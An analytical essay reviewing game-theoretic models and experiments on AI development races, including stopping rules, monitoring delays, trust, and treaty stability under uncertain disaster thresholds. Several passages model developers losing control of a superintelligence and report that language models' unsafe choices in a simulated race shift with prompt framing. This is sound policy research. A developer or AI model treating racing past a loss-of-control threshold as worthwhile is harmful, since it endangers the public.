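Monitoring also works better in a distant race than in a near one. In the model, an unsafe racer that gets caught loses its income for that round. If the chance of being caught is 50 percent a round, always-safe racers do better in a distant race whatever the risk of disaster. In a near race the same inspections have almost no effect, because a racer that gets caught can still win the prize. To deter unsafe racers there, inspectors would have to be able to take away the prize.

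### A racer that does not know W

The table compares what a racer can expect to earn per round in a race of 100 rounds and in a race of a million, when the disaster risk is 60 percent.

| Strategy | 100 rounds, conditional rival | 100 rounds, unsafe rival | A million rounds, conditional rival | A million rounds, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 51.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Always unsafe | 60.8 | 30.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

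Unsafe work has a higher payoff than safe work against either kind of rival in the short race, and a lower payoff against either in the long race. Even with the same prize and the same risk of disaster, a racer's best choice therefore depends on the length of the race, which it doesn't know. Against a rival that is equally likely to be of either kind, the best choice switches from unsafe to safe work at about 2,900 rounds.

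Han and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, because a racer or regulator needs to know only whether the finish is near or distant, not exactly where it is. But the boundary between near and distant depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were 100 times as large, the boundary would be at about 290,000 rounds. A developer that expects runaway self-improvement to be extremely valuable would therefore treat the finish as near even if it thought the threshold was a long way off.

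How likely does a near finish have to be before a racer should cut safety? Suppose it thinks the race lasts either 100 rounds or a million, and that its rival is equally likely to be conditional or unsafe. The answer depends heavily on how it values the future:

- If it goes by average earnings per round, as the model does, a 3.5 percent chance of the short race is enough.
- If it discounts the future by 0.8 percent a round, which is about 10 percent a year if a round is a month, it needs a chance of about 13 percent.
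- If it simply adds up its earnings over the whole race, it should work safely unless it is more than 99.9 percent sure that the race is short, because so much income is at stake in the long one.

An impatient racer therefore bases its choice about safety on the possibility that the finish is near, even when the chance of that is small. Investors who want returns within a few years would push a developer to be more impatient.

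Averaging payoffs per round also favors finishing early. Over the whole short race, an unsafe racer facing a conditional rival can expect to collect about 4,050, compared with 5,100 for working safely. The unsafe racer does better per round only because it finishes after 67 rounds. This way of counting is reasonable if the racer can put the saved time to good use.

The simulated racers copy whatever has worked in many races of the same length. They don't reason about the finish, so none of them is uncertain about W. A developer, by contrast, gets only one attempt at the self-improvement threshold and has no earlier winners to imitate.

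### The experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played as a company against one other participant.

Safe work moved a player forward by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5, and the payoffs per round were the 1, 2, 2.4 and 0.6 given above. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. Only the winner then risked losing everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if the winner had worked unsafely in every round, and proportionally lower if it had done so less often.

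Players did not work more safely with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, though the researchers had registered the prediction that they would before collecting data. From the second round on, the 60 percent group chose unsafe work 55.8 percent of the time and the 90 percent group 56.4 percent. A gambling task that measured each player's willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

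The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose unsafe work 64.0 percent of the time. This differs from the other two groups by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate difference that barely reaches statistical significance. The difference is not significant in regressions that account for paired players influencing each other. The later group also had a different make-up, with 69 percent of its players coming from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent.

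These results fit the theory poorly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the predictions of an evolutionary model of this experiment. The model predicts unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent in the three groups, so unsafe play should collapse as the maximum risk rises from 60 to 90 percent, but people's behaviour did not change between those two levels. Fernández Domingos and Han can match the data more closely, but only by assuming that success has very little influence on which strategies spread.

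The rules may explain part of this. Against a rival that always works safely, a single unsafe round is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round adds a 10 percent risk of losing everything, but it raises the player's expected score from 59 points to about 99. So even at the highest risk level, players had a strong incentive to play an unsafe round.

The rival's last move did predict unsafe work. A player's odds of working unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, or 1.8 times as high in a more detailed regression. Players who worked unsafely in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

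The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players had worked safely in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of working unsafely by about 26 percent, though this estimate is barely significant. After rounds in which the player itself had worked unsafely, the estimated effects are slightly in the opposite direction. In a simpler regression that estimates a single effect of position, being ahead is associated with slightly more unsafe work. I would expect some of this from the rules alone, since players get ahead by working unsafely.

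All the findings about rivals and position come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The races were short and the stakes small. The rules also spare the loser, whereas a developer could not protect itself by coming second if its rival lost control of a dangerous AI. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player facing an always-unsafe rival can expect 16.6 points by working safely once and then copying the rival, because the player stays half a step behind and never faces the risk. Matching the rival from the start brings only 6.8 points.

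### The same race with language models

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against itself, and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people worked unsafely 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 was at 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano at 54 percent.

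Players with similar averages can behave differently. The researchers sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but over half of its games matched none of the patterns.

The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. Claude Opus 5 worked unsafely in almost every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high, which is much closer to the sharp switch in the theory than people's behavior was.

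It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. Its choices also changed when the researchers told a different story around the same rules.

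Instructions had an even larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was highly tolerant of risk, instead of highly averse to it, raised unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured willingness to take risks made almost no difference. Anyone simulating an AI race with language models could therefore get nearly any result by describing the players differently, so these simulations are weak evidence about how real developers would behave.

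### What the players knew about the finish

Neither experiment compares a near finish with a distant one. A prize of 100 over an average of nine rounds is worth about 11 a round, nearly three times the shared income of 4, so every group played something closer to a near race. Cutting the prize to 5 would have created a distant race without making it longer. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, a conditional player would then expect 11.5 points against a conditional opponent, compared with 9.4 for an unsafe player, and 16.6 against an unsafe opponent, compared with 8.2. If people still worked unsafely more than half the time, distance would matter much less than the model implies.

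The instructions also told the human players the odds of the race ending. Pham and colleagues kept the same 20 percent rule and did not tell the language models in advance which round would be last. After the fifth round, this rule made the race memoryless, like the basic patent race, so players had no reason to think the finish was getting closer or further away.

Real racers have to guess the odds, and their guesses change as the race goes on. Under some of the priors described earlier, each step that fails to reach the finish makes it seem further away, which in this model is a reason to work more safely. Under others, such as the uniform prior, each failed step makes the finish seem closer, which gives the racer more reason to cut safety. In some experiments on climate cooperation, players did not know where a threshold was, but they were trying to avoid it together, not to reach it first.

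## Stopping short of a threshold nobody can see

If crossing the self-improvement threshold would be a disaster, a racer does best to stop before reaching it, but must choose where to stop without knowing how close the threshold is. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with these remarks, then ask how far two such firms would go without an agreement.

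In their model, two firms advance at the same steady speed, and each decides when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning profits from the technology it already has. Those profits are higher the further the firm has advanced and lower the further its rival has. Until both firms have stopped, there is a hazard rate λ of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and after that there is no risk.

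The hazard λ depends only on the leader's level, so disaster can be modeled as striking when the leader crosses a hidden threshold. Both firms know λ at every level, which is equivalent to sharing one prior over where that threshold lies.

### The stopping rule

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. The firm earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 10 percent, so stopping now is worth 10. One more step would raise its profits by 3 percent. If the step carries a 2 percent chance of disaster, taking it is worth 98 percent of 10.3, or 10.09, and the firm should go on. If the chance is 4 percent, the step is worth only 9.89 and the firm should stop.

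In general, let g be the proportional growth in profit per unit of progress, π the yearly profit and ρ the discount rate. A further step of small size dx changes the firm's expected value by

(g − λ) × (π ÷ ρ) × dx

So the firm should continue as long as g is greater than λ. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss are both fractions of the same future profits.

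### The ceiling and the floor

The value of g depends on where the rival stands. Fudenberg and Koh get an upper bound on the frontier by imagining a firm that always assumes its rival will advance no further. This firm is too optimistic, since it expects to win customers from a rival that is in fact keeping up. In every equilibrium, the race stops at or below the level where even this firm would stop.

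To see why, suppose both firms have reached that level. If one stops, the other has nothing to gain by continuing alone, so it stops at once. Either firm can therefore end the danger by stopping. If a firm continues, the best it can hope for is that its rival advances no further, and even then the extra profit would not be worth the risk. The argument extends to more than two firms.

The lower bound is the point where a monopolist would stop. A monopolist here is a firm whose rival never left the starting level. The firm that stops last has a rival at least that advanced. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a more advanced rival never reduces a firm's proportional gain from progress, so the last firm has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist. The firms also can't both stop at some earlier level, because each would want to continue once the other had stopped.

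In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share. Each year of progress raises the value of a firm's product by 30 percent, and a one-year lead gives it 73 percent of the market. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year, so after t years it is 0.2 × e^(0.4t).

When the firms are level and the rival makes no further progress, a little more progress raises a firm's profit at a rate of 0.8 a year, with 0.3 from the better product and 0.5 from customers won from the rival. The hazard reaches 0.8 after 3.47 years, so the ceiling is 3.47 years. For a firm whose rival is still at the start, the gain from new customers shrinks as its lead grows. Its total gain falls to 0.43 after 1.91 years, when the hazard is also 0.43, so the floor is 1.91 years.

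But when both firms advance together, neither wins customers from the other. Their combined profits grow at only 0.3 a year, so they would do best to stop together after 1.01 years. The table shows what each firm could expect at the start if both stopped at a given point. Each firm earns 1 a year at the start, and the discount rate is 10 percent.

| Where both firms stop | Years of progress | Chance of disaster on the way | Value to each firm |
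|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
| Best point for the two together | 1.01 | 22% | 10.5 |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% | 10.1 |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% | 7.3 |

With these numbers, both firms race to the ceiling. They observe each other perfectly, agree about the danger and stop in an orderly way, but each would still have been better off if neither had started. A firm that refused to race would do even worse, because its rival would go on alone to the floor and leave it with an expected payoff of only 2.1.

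If market share is more sensitive to a lead, the firms may stop at different times, both before the ceiling. When the first firm stops early, its rival can get far enough ahead that winning the remaining customers is no longer worth the danger, so the rival stops sooner than it otherwise would.

Under an exponential prior, λ never changes, so the firms stop only if the gain from progress falls. In the market-share example, the gain stays at 0.8 while the firms are level, so they would stop at once if λ were above 0.8. If λ were lower, there would be no ceiling. But once one firm had stopped, the other's gain would fall towards 0.3 as its lead grew, so the race could still end if λ were between 0.3 and 0.8. If λ were below 0.3, the race would never end. In another of the paper's examples, λ is always 1 and each further step adds proportionally less profit. The floor is then at 0.69, with a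 50 percent chance of disaster on the way there, and the ceiling is at 0.82, with a 56 percent chance. Competition adds little risk in that example because even a monopolist would accept a 50 percent chance of disaster.

### When news of a stop is slow

The ceiling holds because each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Fudenberg and Koh next consider what happens when a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to its rival and remains exposed to the disaster.

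Their example makes the danger extreme. A year of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent, while the hazard is 1 a year. The hazard is greater than the gain, so the ceiling is at the starting level and both firms should stop at once. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing forever is worth 1.18. If one firm stops and its rival never finds out, the firm that stops gets 0.74.

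If news is slow enough, a firm that expects its rival to race until it hears of a stop does better by racing too. Racing for ever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain. With a for the firm's own gain from progress and b for the loss its rival's progress causes, this happens if the average delay is longer than

(λ − a + b) ÷ (ρ × a)

which is 15 years in the example. The firms would put up with such a long delay because racing is worth so little that even a small chance of being noticed in time is enough to justify stopping. With a hazard of 0.6, the critical delay falls to 7 years, and with the original hazard and a discount rate of 50 percent it is 3 years. Slow news alone therefore seems unlikely to trap two firms that agree about the danger, unless they are very impatient. And even with slow news, stopping together remains an equilibrium.

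When news travels fast, each firm is also tempted to stop second, because the second to stop gets a little further ahead. Fudenberg and Koh compare this to a war of attrition, in which both sides lose by holding out but neither wants to give in first.

A firm gains little by holding out if news travels fast. In the example, with an average delay of one day, stopping second instead of first is worth about 7.5 days' profit. Each day that both firms keep racing costs each of them about that much, so a firm should hold out only if it expects its rival to stop within about a day.

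Fudenberg and Koh prove that the average overshoot past the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay once news is fast enough. Their formula limits it to about 15 days of extra progress for a one-day delay and 7.5 days for a half-day delay. These limits cover every equilibrium, so the overshoot in a given one may be smaller.

### When a rival may never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust here is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

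Rational firms can stop in two ways. They can stop simultaneously, for example at a date both expect, or one can stop first and hope the other follows when it hears. Simultaneous stopping fails if a firm would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. Stopping first fails if a firm thinks its rival is too unlikely to follow.

Suppose news takes three years on average, with the other numbers as before. The model then has three zones:

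- If trust is below 7.5 percent, both firms race for ever in every equilibrium.
- Between 7.5 and 24 percent, stopping together at once and racing for ever are both equilibria.
- Above 24 percent, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would rather stop first. Rational firms may still race on by chance in some equilibria, but this becomes much less likely as trust grows.

Faster news can make matters worse by making a firm more willing to wait for confirmation before it stops. Suppose both firms are due to stop now, and one has trust of about 8 percent, which falls in the middle zone. If its rival never stops, waiting leaves the firm 0.44 better off, the difference between racing for ever and stopping alone. If its rival has stopped, waiting prolongs the danger until the news arrives, which leaves the firm 5.4 worse off with a three-year delay but only 3.1 worse off with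 a one-year delay.

Weighted by the firm's trust, waiting has an expected loss of 0.44 and an expected saving of 0.40 when news takes three years to arrive, so the firm stops on time. When news takes one year, the expected loss falls to 0.26, so the firm waits. Its rival reasons the same way, so neither stops. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news arrives even faster.

| Average delay of the news | Outcome with trust of about 8 percent |
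|---|---|
| 3 years | Stopping together and racing for ever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | Both firms race for ever in every equilibrium |
| 6 months | Two rational firms race for ever with a chance of at most 90% |
| 1 month | Two rational firms race for ever with a chance of at most 38% |

At this level of trust, every delay between about seven months and 2.3 years leads to certain disaster. Once stopping first is worthwhile, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (a/b)², where a is the lowest odds of the rival being rational that make stopping first worthwhile, and b is the odds the firm actually assigns. With a six-month delay, trust of about 8 percent is barely enough to make stopping first worthwhile, so the limit is weak. With trust of 50 percent and a one-month delay, the limit is 0.3 percent.

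The trust needed here is surprisingly low, mainly because the example is so dangerous. With a one-year delay, trust must exceed 11 percent to rule out perpetual racing if the hazard is 1, and 25 percent if the hazard is 0.6. A milder danger makes racing more attractive, so a firm needs more confidence in its rival before it will stop. The order of events matters more than these numbers, because a modest improvement in monitoring could destroy one way of stopping before it makes the other possible.

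### How much depends on the assumptions

The ceiling depends on the assumption that the two firms agree on the hazard. In the market-share example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is half as high as the other does. If the cautious firm stops at 3.47, the confident one goes on alone to about 4.4. The cautious firm would put the chance of getting that far without a disaster at only 9 percent. It might not even stop at 3.47, because stopping would no longer end the danger. So when racers have different priors, the more optimistic one has more influence on how far the frontier goes.

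The model leaves out falling hazards. Comparing g with λ one step at a time would not be enough there, because a firm might accept a few steps that look bad on their own to reach a level where it thinks the danger has mostly passed.

The firms also expect a disaster to harm them equally. If one expected to keep half its profits afterwards, it would behave just like the firm that believed the hazard was half as large. If a disaster cost each firm twice as much as its future profits, both would tolerate half the hazard. The ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73 and the chance of disaster from 78 to 39 percent.

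In this model, a larger shared disaster restrains both firms, because a firm at the ceiling knows that its rival will stop if it stops. It has no such effect in Tan's preemption model, where each racer expects its rival to deploy anyway.

Neither firm counts harm to anyone else. In the market-share example, if the public's loss were more than half as large as the firms' lost profits, the total damage would outweigh the firms' combined gain from the first step. Benefits to customers could make up the difference, but the firms' choices wouldn't fully reflect those either.

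In the model, a firm that stops can't resume. Fudenberg and Koh justify this by arguing that a firm that gives up development may find it too expensive to rebuild its teams and infrastructure. That argument fits a firm that leaves the industry better than one that pauses a training run and keeps its chips and staff. In an earlier draft, they say that the ceiling no longer holds if firms can resume. Threats to restart could keep a race going past the ceiling, but they could also make both firms stop much earlier. In the market-share example, each firm might stop after 1.01 years, knowing that the other would resume if it didn't. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms choose their speed instead of stopping for good, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace.

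A further assumption may matter even more: the danger ends when development stops. An AI system that is already in use might still cause a disaster. The earlier draft considers a permanent hazard that depends on the highest level anyone has reached. Stopping then prevents only further increases in the hazard, so a firm whose rival is frozen should stop when

g ≤ λ′ ÷ (ρ + λ)

where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises with progress. A high but constant hazard would not stop anyone. Raising the hazard by the same amount at every level makes the race longer, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

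In the market-share example, this change removes the ceiling. The right-hand side never exceeds 0.4, while the gain from progress is always 0.8 when the two firms are level. A firm whose rival was stuck at the start would still stop, after about 3 years. So the theory's reassuring conclusion, that watchful and rational firms stop somewhere, depends on stopping making them safe.

Fudenberg and Koh also conjecture that stopping first could backfire if having a second firm close to the frontier adds to the danger. If one firm stopped, the race would become safer for the other, which might then continue for longer.

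### If a racer sees the threshold as the prize

A racer that hopes to control what lies beyond the threshold has a different reason to stop or go on. Suppose a firm that crosses keeps control with probability q and wins a prize worth v times its current business, and that otherwise it loses everything. With its rival frozen, it should continue as long as

g > λ × (1 − qv)

If the prize is worth five times the firm's business and the chance of control is 10 percent, the firm tolerates twice the hazard it did before. In the market-share example, its stopping point moves from 3.47 to 5.2. With the same chance of control, if the prize is worth more than ten times the firm's business, the right-hand side is negative and the firm never stops.

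More generally, crossing is worthwhile for the firm once q exceeds 1/v, so a developer that expects a very large prize could race towards the threshold even if it believes it would probably lose control. If the prize is worth ten times the firm's business, the cutoff is 10 percent. The firm then has a stopping point if it puts its chance of control at 8 percent, but not if it puts it at 12 percent.

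This changes how to read the results on trust. Fudenberg and Koh call a firm that never stops "crazy", but it could be a rational firm that is a little more optimistic about control than its rival. A cautious developer would then have to judge whether its rival shares its pessimism, which is harder to establish than whether the rival is rational. Better monitoring would also be less useful, because a firm that wanted the prize would have no reason to stop on learning that its rival had stopped and left the prize to it.

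A larger market can also have opposite effects in different models. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, AI progress cuts production costs, and a larger market makes both firms stop sooner. The firms already earn good profits, so cheaper production increases those profits by a smaller proportion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, these firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. The effects probably differ because a larger market raises what a firm already has to lose in the first model, while in the second it raises what a firm hopes to win or fears losing to a rival.

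According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the same model predicts that if one company can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. All of them can then end up better off.

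## Whether an unknown threshold makes agreement easier or harder

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms with no agreement can race well past the point where both would do best to stop. An agreement that held could prevent this. Climate research suggests that agreements collapse when nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, but in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the 2026 model of a leading and a lagging state, moderate uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of ignorance.

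### A tipping point that enforces its own treaty

Climate treaties often fail because each country benefits from the others' emissions cuts but saves money by not making its own. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if nobody defected.

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) argues that a known tipping point can give countries a reason to keep a climate agreement. Suppose countries must cut emissions by 150 units in total to avoid a catastrophe, and have agreed to cut exactly that much. A country that cuts one unit less than it agreed to brings the catastrophe on everybody, including itself. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do.

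The countries now face a *coordination game*. It is stable for all of them to cut emissions, because "nature herself enforces an agreement", as Barrett puts it, but it is also stable for none of them to. They only have to settle on the better outcome, which treaties are good at helping them do.

If the tipping point could lie anywhere in a wide range, a country that cuts one unit less raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly. The country saves the full cost of that unit, while most of the added risk falls on others, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Barrett finds that this uncertainty can make countries want a larger total cut as a precaution, yet lead them to make a smaller one.

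Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect in his model. The tipping point is still known, and countries that judge losses by their expected size treat an uncertain loss the same as a certain loss equal to its average.

### The experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. Then they contributed once, anonymously.

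When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one player in each contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7 percent chance.

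In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then ran the game with 300 more students and three narrower ranges. The table combines the two experiments.

| Threshold | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Remaining groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | no chance |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 30 to 80% chance |
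| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | no chance |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | no chance |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | one with a 7% chance |

Cooperation returned when the range narrowed from 20 chips to 10, and a short calculation explains why. Within a range of 20 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 5 percentage points. This is worth €0.75 to the player who contributes it, plus the €0.05 return, so a €1 chip is a bad buy. In a range of 10 chips, the same chip is worth €1.55. In general, contributing is worthwhile for the individual if

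width of the range ≤ X ÷ (c − b)

where X is the loss, c the cost of a chip and b the return on it. Here the limit is 15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8 chips. For the group as a whole, a €1 chip is worth €2 even in the widest range.

Talking did not get players to contribute enough. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, they proposed an average target of 166 and together pledged about 158, but contributed only 77. Only 18 percent of players gave as much as they had pledged, compared with 98 percent when they knew the threshold.

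The results fit the theory well but not perfectly. The theory predicts zero contributions beyond the dividing line, but the players kept buying at least some of the cheap chips. The difference between eight successes and four is not statistically significant, but ten groups per condition are too few to show that a narrow range does no harm.

Later work mostly agrees. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports a version of the game with repeated rounds, in which players received a warning partway through. Contributions recovered when the warning narrowed the uncertainty to within 10 percent of the threshold, but hardly changed when it was narrowed only to within 30 percent. People outside the laboratory may be more cooperative. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had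 256 Colombian fishers play a fishing game, and those facing thresholds kept cooperating on average.

In most of these experiments, players know the odds, whereas an AI developer has only competing priors. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* briefly reviews studies in which players don't know the probabilities either. Some find that groups do worse without them, and others find no significant difference.

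### A race that luck can decide

Nobody wins a prize in the climate game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states compete for superintelligence, and each chooses to race or to pause. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead and σ is what the paper calls technological uncertainty. With a lead of 0.1, the frontrunner wins 73 percent of the time if σ is 0.1, but only 62 percent of the time if σ is 0.2. A low σ gives the race high *decisiveness*, which means that a small lead is very likely to win.

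The table applies the paper's formulas to two equal states, assuming the loser of a safe race gets nothing. Racing against a rival that pauses is equivalent to adding 0.15 to a state's lead. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1, and both states lose C if control is lost.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing while the rival pauses | 82% | 68% |
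| C above which a mutual pause is stable | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| C above which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

Doubling σ halves the harm a disaster must do (C) for a pause to be stable, because racing gives less of an advantage when luck matters more. Raising the payoff for second place has a similar effect. If the loser of a safe race gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the required C at σ = 0.1 also falls to 0.8.

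When luck matters more, even a state that is behind can choose to pause. Suppose that C is 2 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2. At σ = 0.1 the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. At σ = 0.2 both pause, because racing would raise the laggard's chance only from 27 to 44 percent, which isn't enough to justify the danger.

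*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a state needs odds of about 3 to 1 on winning, or a 75 percent chance, before breaking an agreement looks rational. This assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 on the paper's scale and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10 percent. The 82 percent in the table is above 75 percent and the 68 percent is below it. The comparison is rough because the two models count losses differently, but it suggests that a modest change in decisiveness could determine whether a deal succeeds.

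In the range between the last two rows of the table, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the real contest has this structure, which it calls a trust dilemma. Hassabis's conditional support for a pause is what we would expect in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, he would prefer to carry on while the others paused.

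The parameter σ measures luck, but the paper misleadingly presents it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it, even when both "pause". This makes the pause more like an agreement to proceed safely than a moratorium.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible would not change anyone's choices in this model, because it would shrink the prize and the danger in the same proportion, and racing has no other downside. In the toy race in the first section, such doubt encouraged restraint, but only because sprinting cost money whether or not a threshold existed.

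### Changing one uncertainty at a time

Suppose two equally advanced developers know that the threshold for disaster is equally likely to be any capability level from 60 to 160. They agree to stop at 60 and split a prize of 100 equally. One of them could secretly continue to 70, which would reduce its payoff by 15 and carry a 10 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize and causes each developer to lose 100. If there is no disaster, the cheater takes the whole prize 90 percent of the time. Its expected payoff from cheating is therefore (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 100) − 15 = 56, compared with 50 from keeping the agreement.

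Each later row of the table changes one thing from this starting case. In every row, the threshold's average position is 110 and the agreed limit is at the bottom of the range.

| | Value of cheating | Value of keeping the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 56 | 50 |
| Threshold between 100 and 120 | −20 | 50 |
| Threshold known to be at 110 | −115 | 50 |
| Cheater wins only 60% of the time | 29 | 50 |
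| Even chance that there is neither prize nor danger | 20.5 | 25 |

An agreement is easier to sustain when the parties know more about where the danger begins, as Barrett would predict. It also helps if they know less about who would win, or doubt that there is anything to win. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on what they are uncertain about, and a single measurement could reduce more than one kind. For example, a test that located the threshold more precisely might also prove that it exists, which would remove the doubt that there is anything to win.

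With these numbers, the agreement holds if the range is narrower than 76 levels. But if a one-level lead won the race as reliably as a ten-level lead, a cheater could take a much smaller risk for the same reward, and the range would have to be narrower than 7.6 levels. Sustaining an agreement therefore requires much better knowledge of the danger when a small lead is enough to win.

All of this assumes that the developers want to avoid the threshold. If one of them expected to gain 100 by crossing it, cheating would be worth 76 in the starting case and 85 if the threshold were known to be at 110, so knowing the location would make that developer more likely to cheat.

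### From ten countries to a few racers

The AI race has far fewer leading competitors than the world has countries, which should make agreement easier. In the chip game, players can cope with a range of possible thresholds up to 15.8 chips wide, whatever the size of the group. For ten players facing an average threshold of 150, that is about a tenth of the threshold. For two players with the same costs, the same loss and an average threshold of 30, it would be about half. Barrett also finds that a treaty between two or three countries can hold even where a known tipping point is not enough to enforce it. If one of three countries left, the other two would do best to cut emissions much less, and that prospect keeps the third from leaving.

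The gain from being first, however, makes agreement harder. A player who cheats in the chip game saves €0.95 net for each chip withheld. If cheating brought five times as much, the range of possible thresholds would have to be one-fifth as wide, or about 3 chips, to deter it. A developer that expected to dominate its rivals after crossing the threshold might have a far stronger incentive to cheat than that.

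Emission cuts add up, so other countries can make up for one that does too little. But in an AI race, the danger may depend only on the most advanced racer, in which case restraint by the others can't make up for one racer crossing the threshold. In Tan's model, where each racer expects its rival to deploy anyway, even learning exactly where the threshold lies wouldn't deter anyone.

Developers' ability to watch one another probably matters most. The students contributed simultaneously and only once, so nobody could respond to a cheat. Suppose the other developer in the starting case above sees the breach and immediately advances ten levels too. Each then has an even chance of the prize if there is no disaster, so cheating is worth 45 − 10 − 15, or 20. The agreement holds even though the threshold is as uncertain as before. Detection has to be fast enough to deny the cheater its lead, and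 the previous section showed that the speed of news can have awkward effects.

Racers that watch each other over many rounds can also threaten to abandon an agreement for good after a breach. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated pace every round. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving each round, whatever they choose, and its arrival ends the game. The threat to abandon the agreement works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because a country that breaks the agreement then loses many rounds of income from cooperation.

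Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, that winning is worth 100 more than losing, and that acceleration by either country lowers each country's expected payoff by 5. Compared with both accelerating, in each round without AGI each country earns 2 more if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone earns 4 more. In the model, the agreement then holds only if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below about 26 percent.

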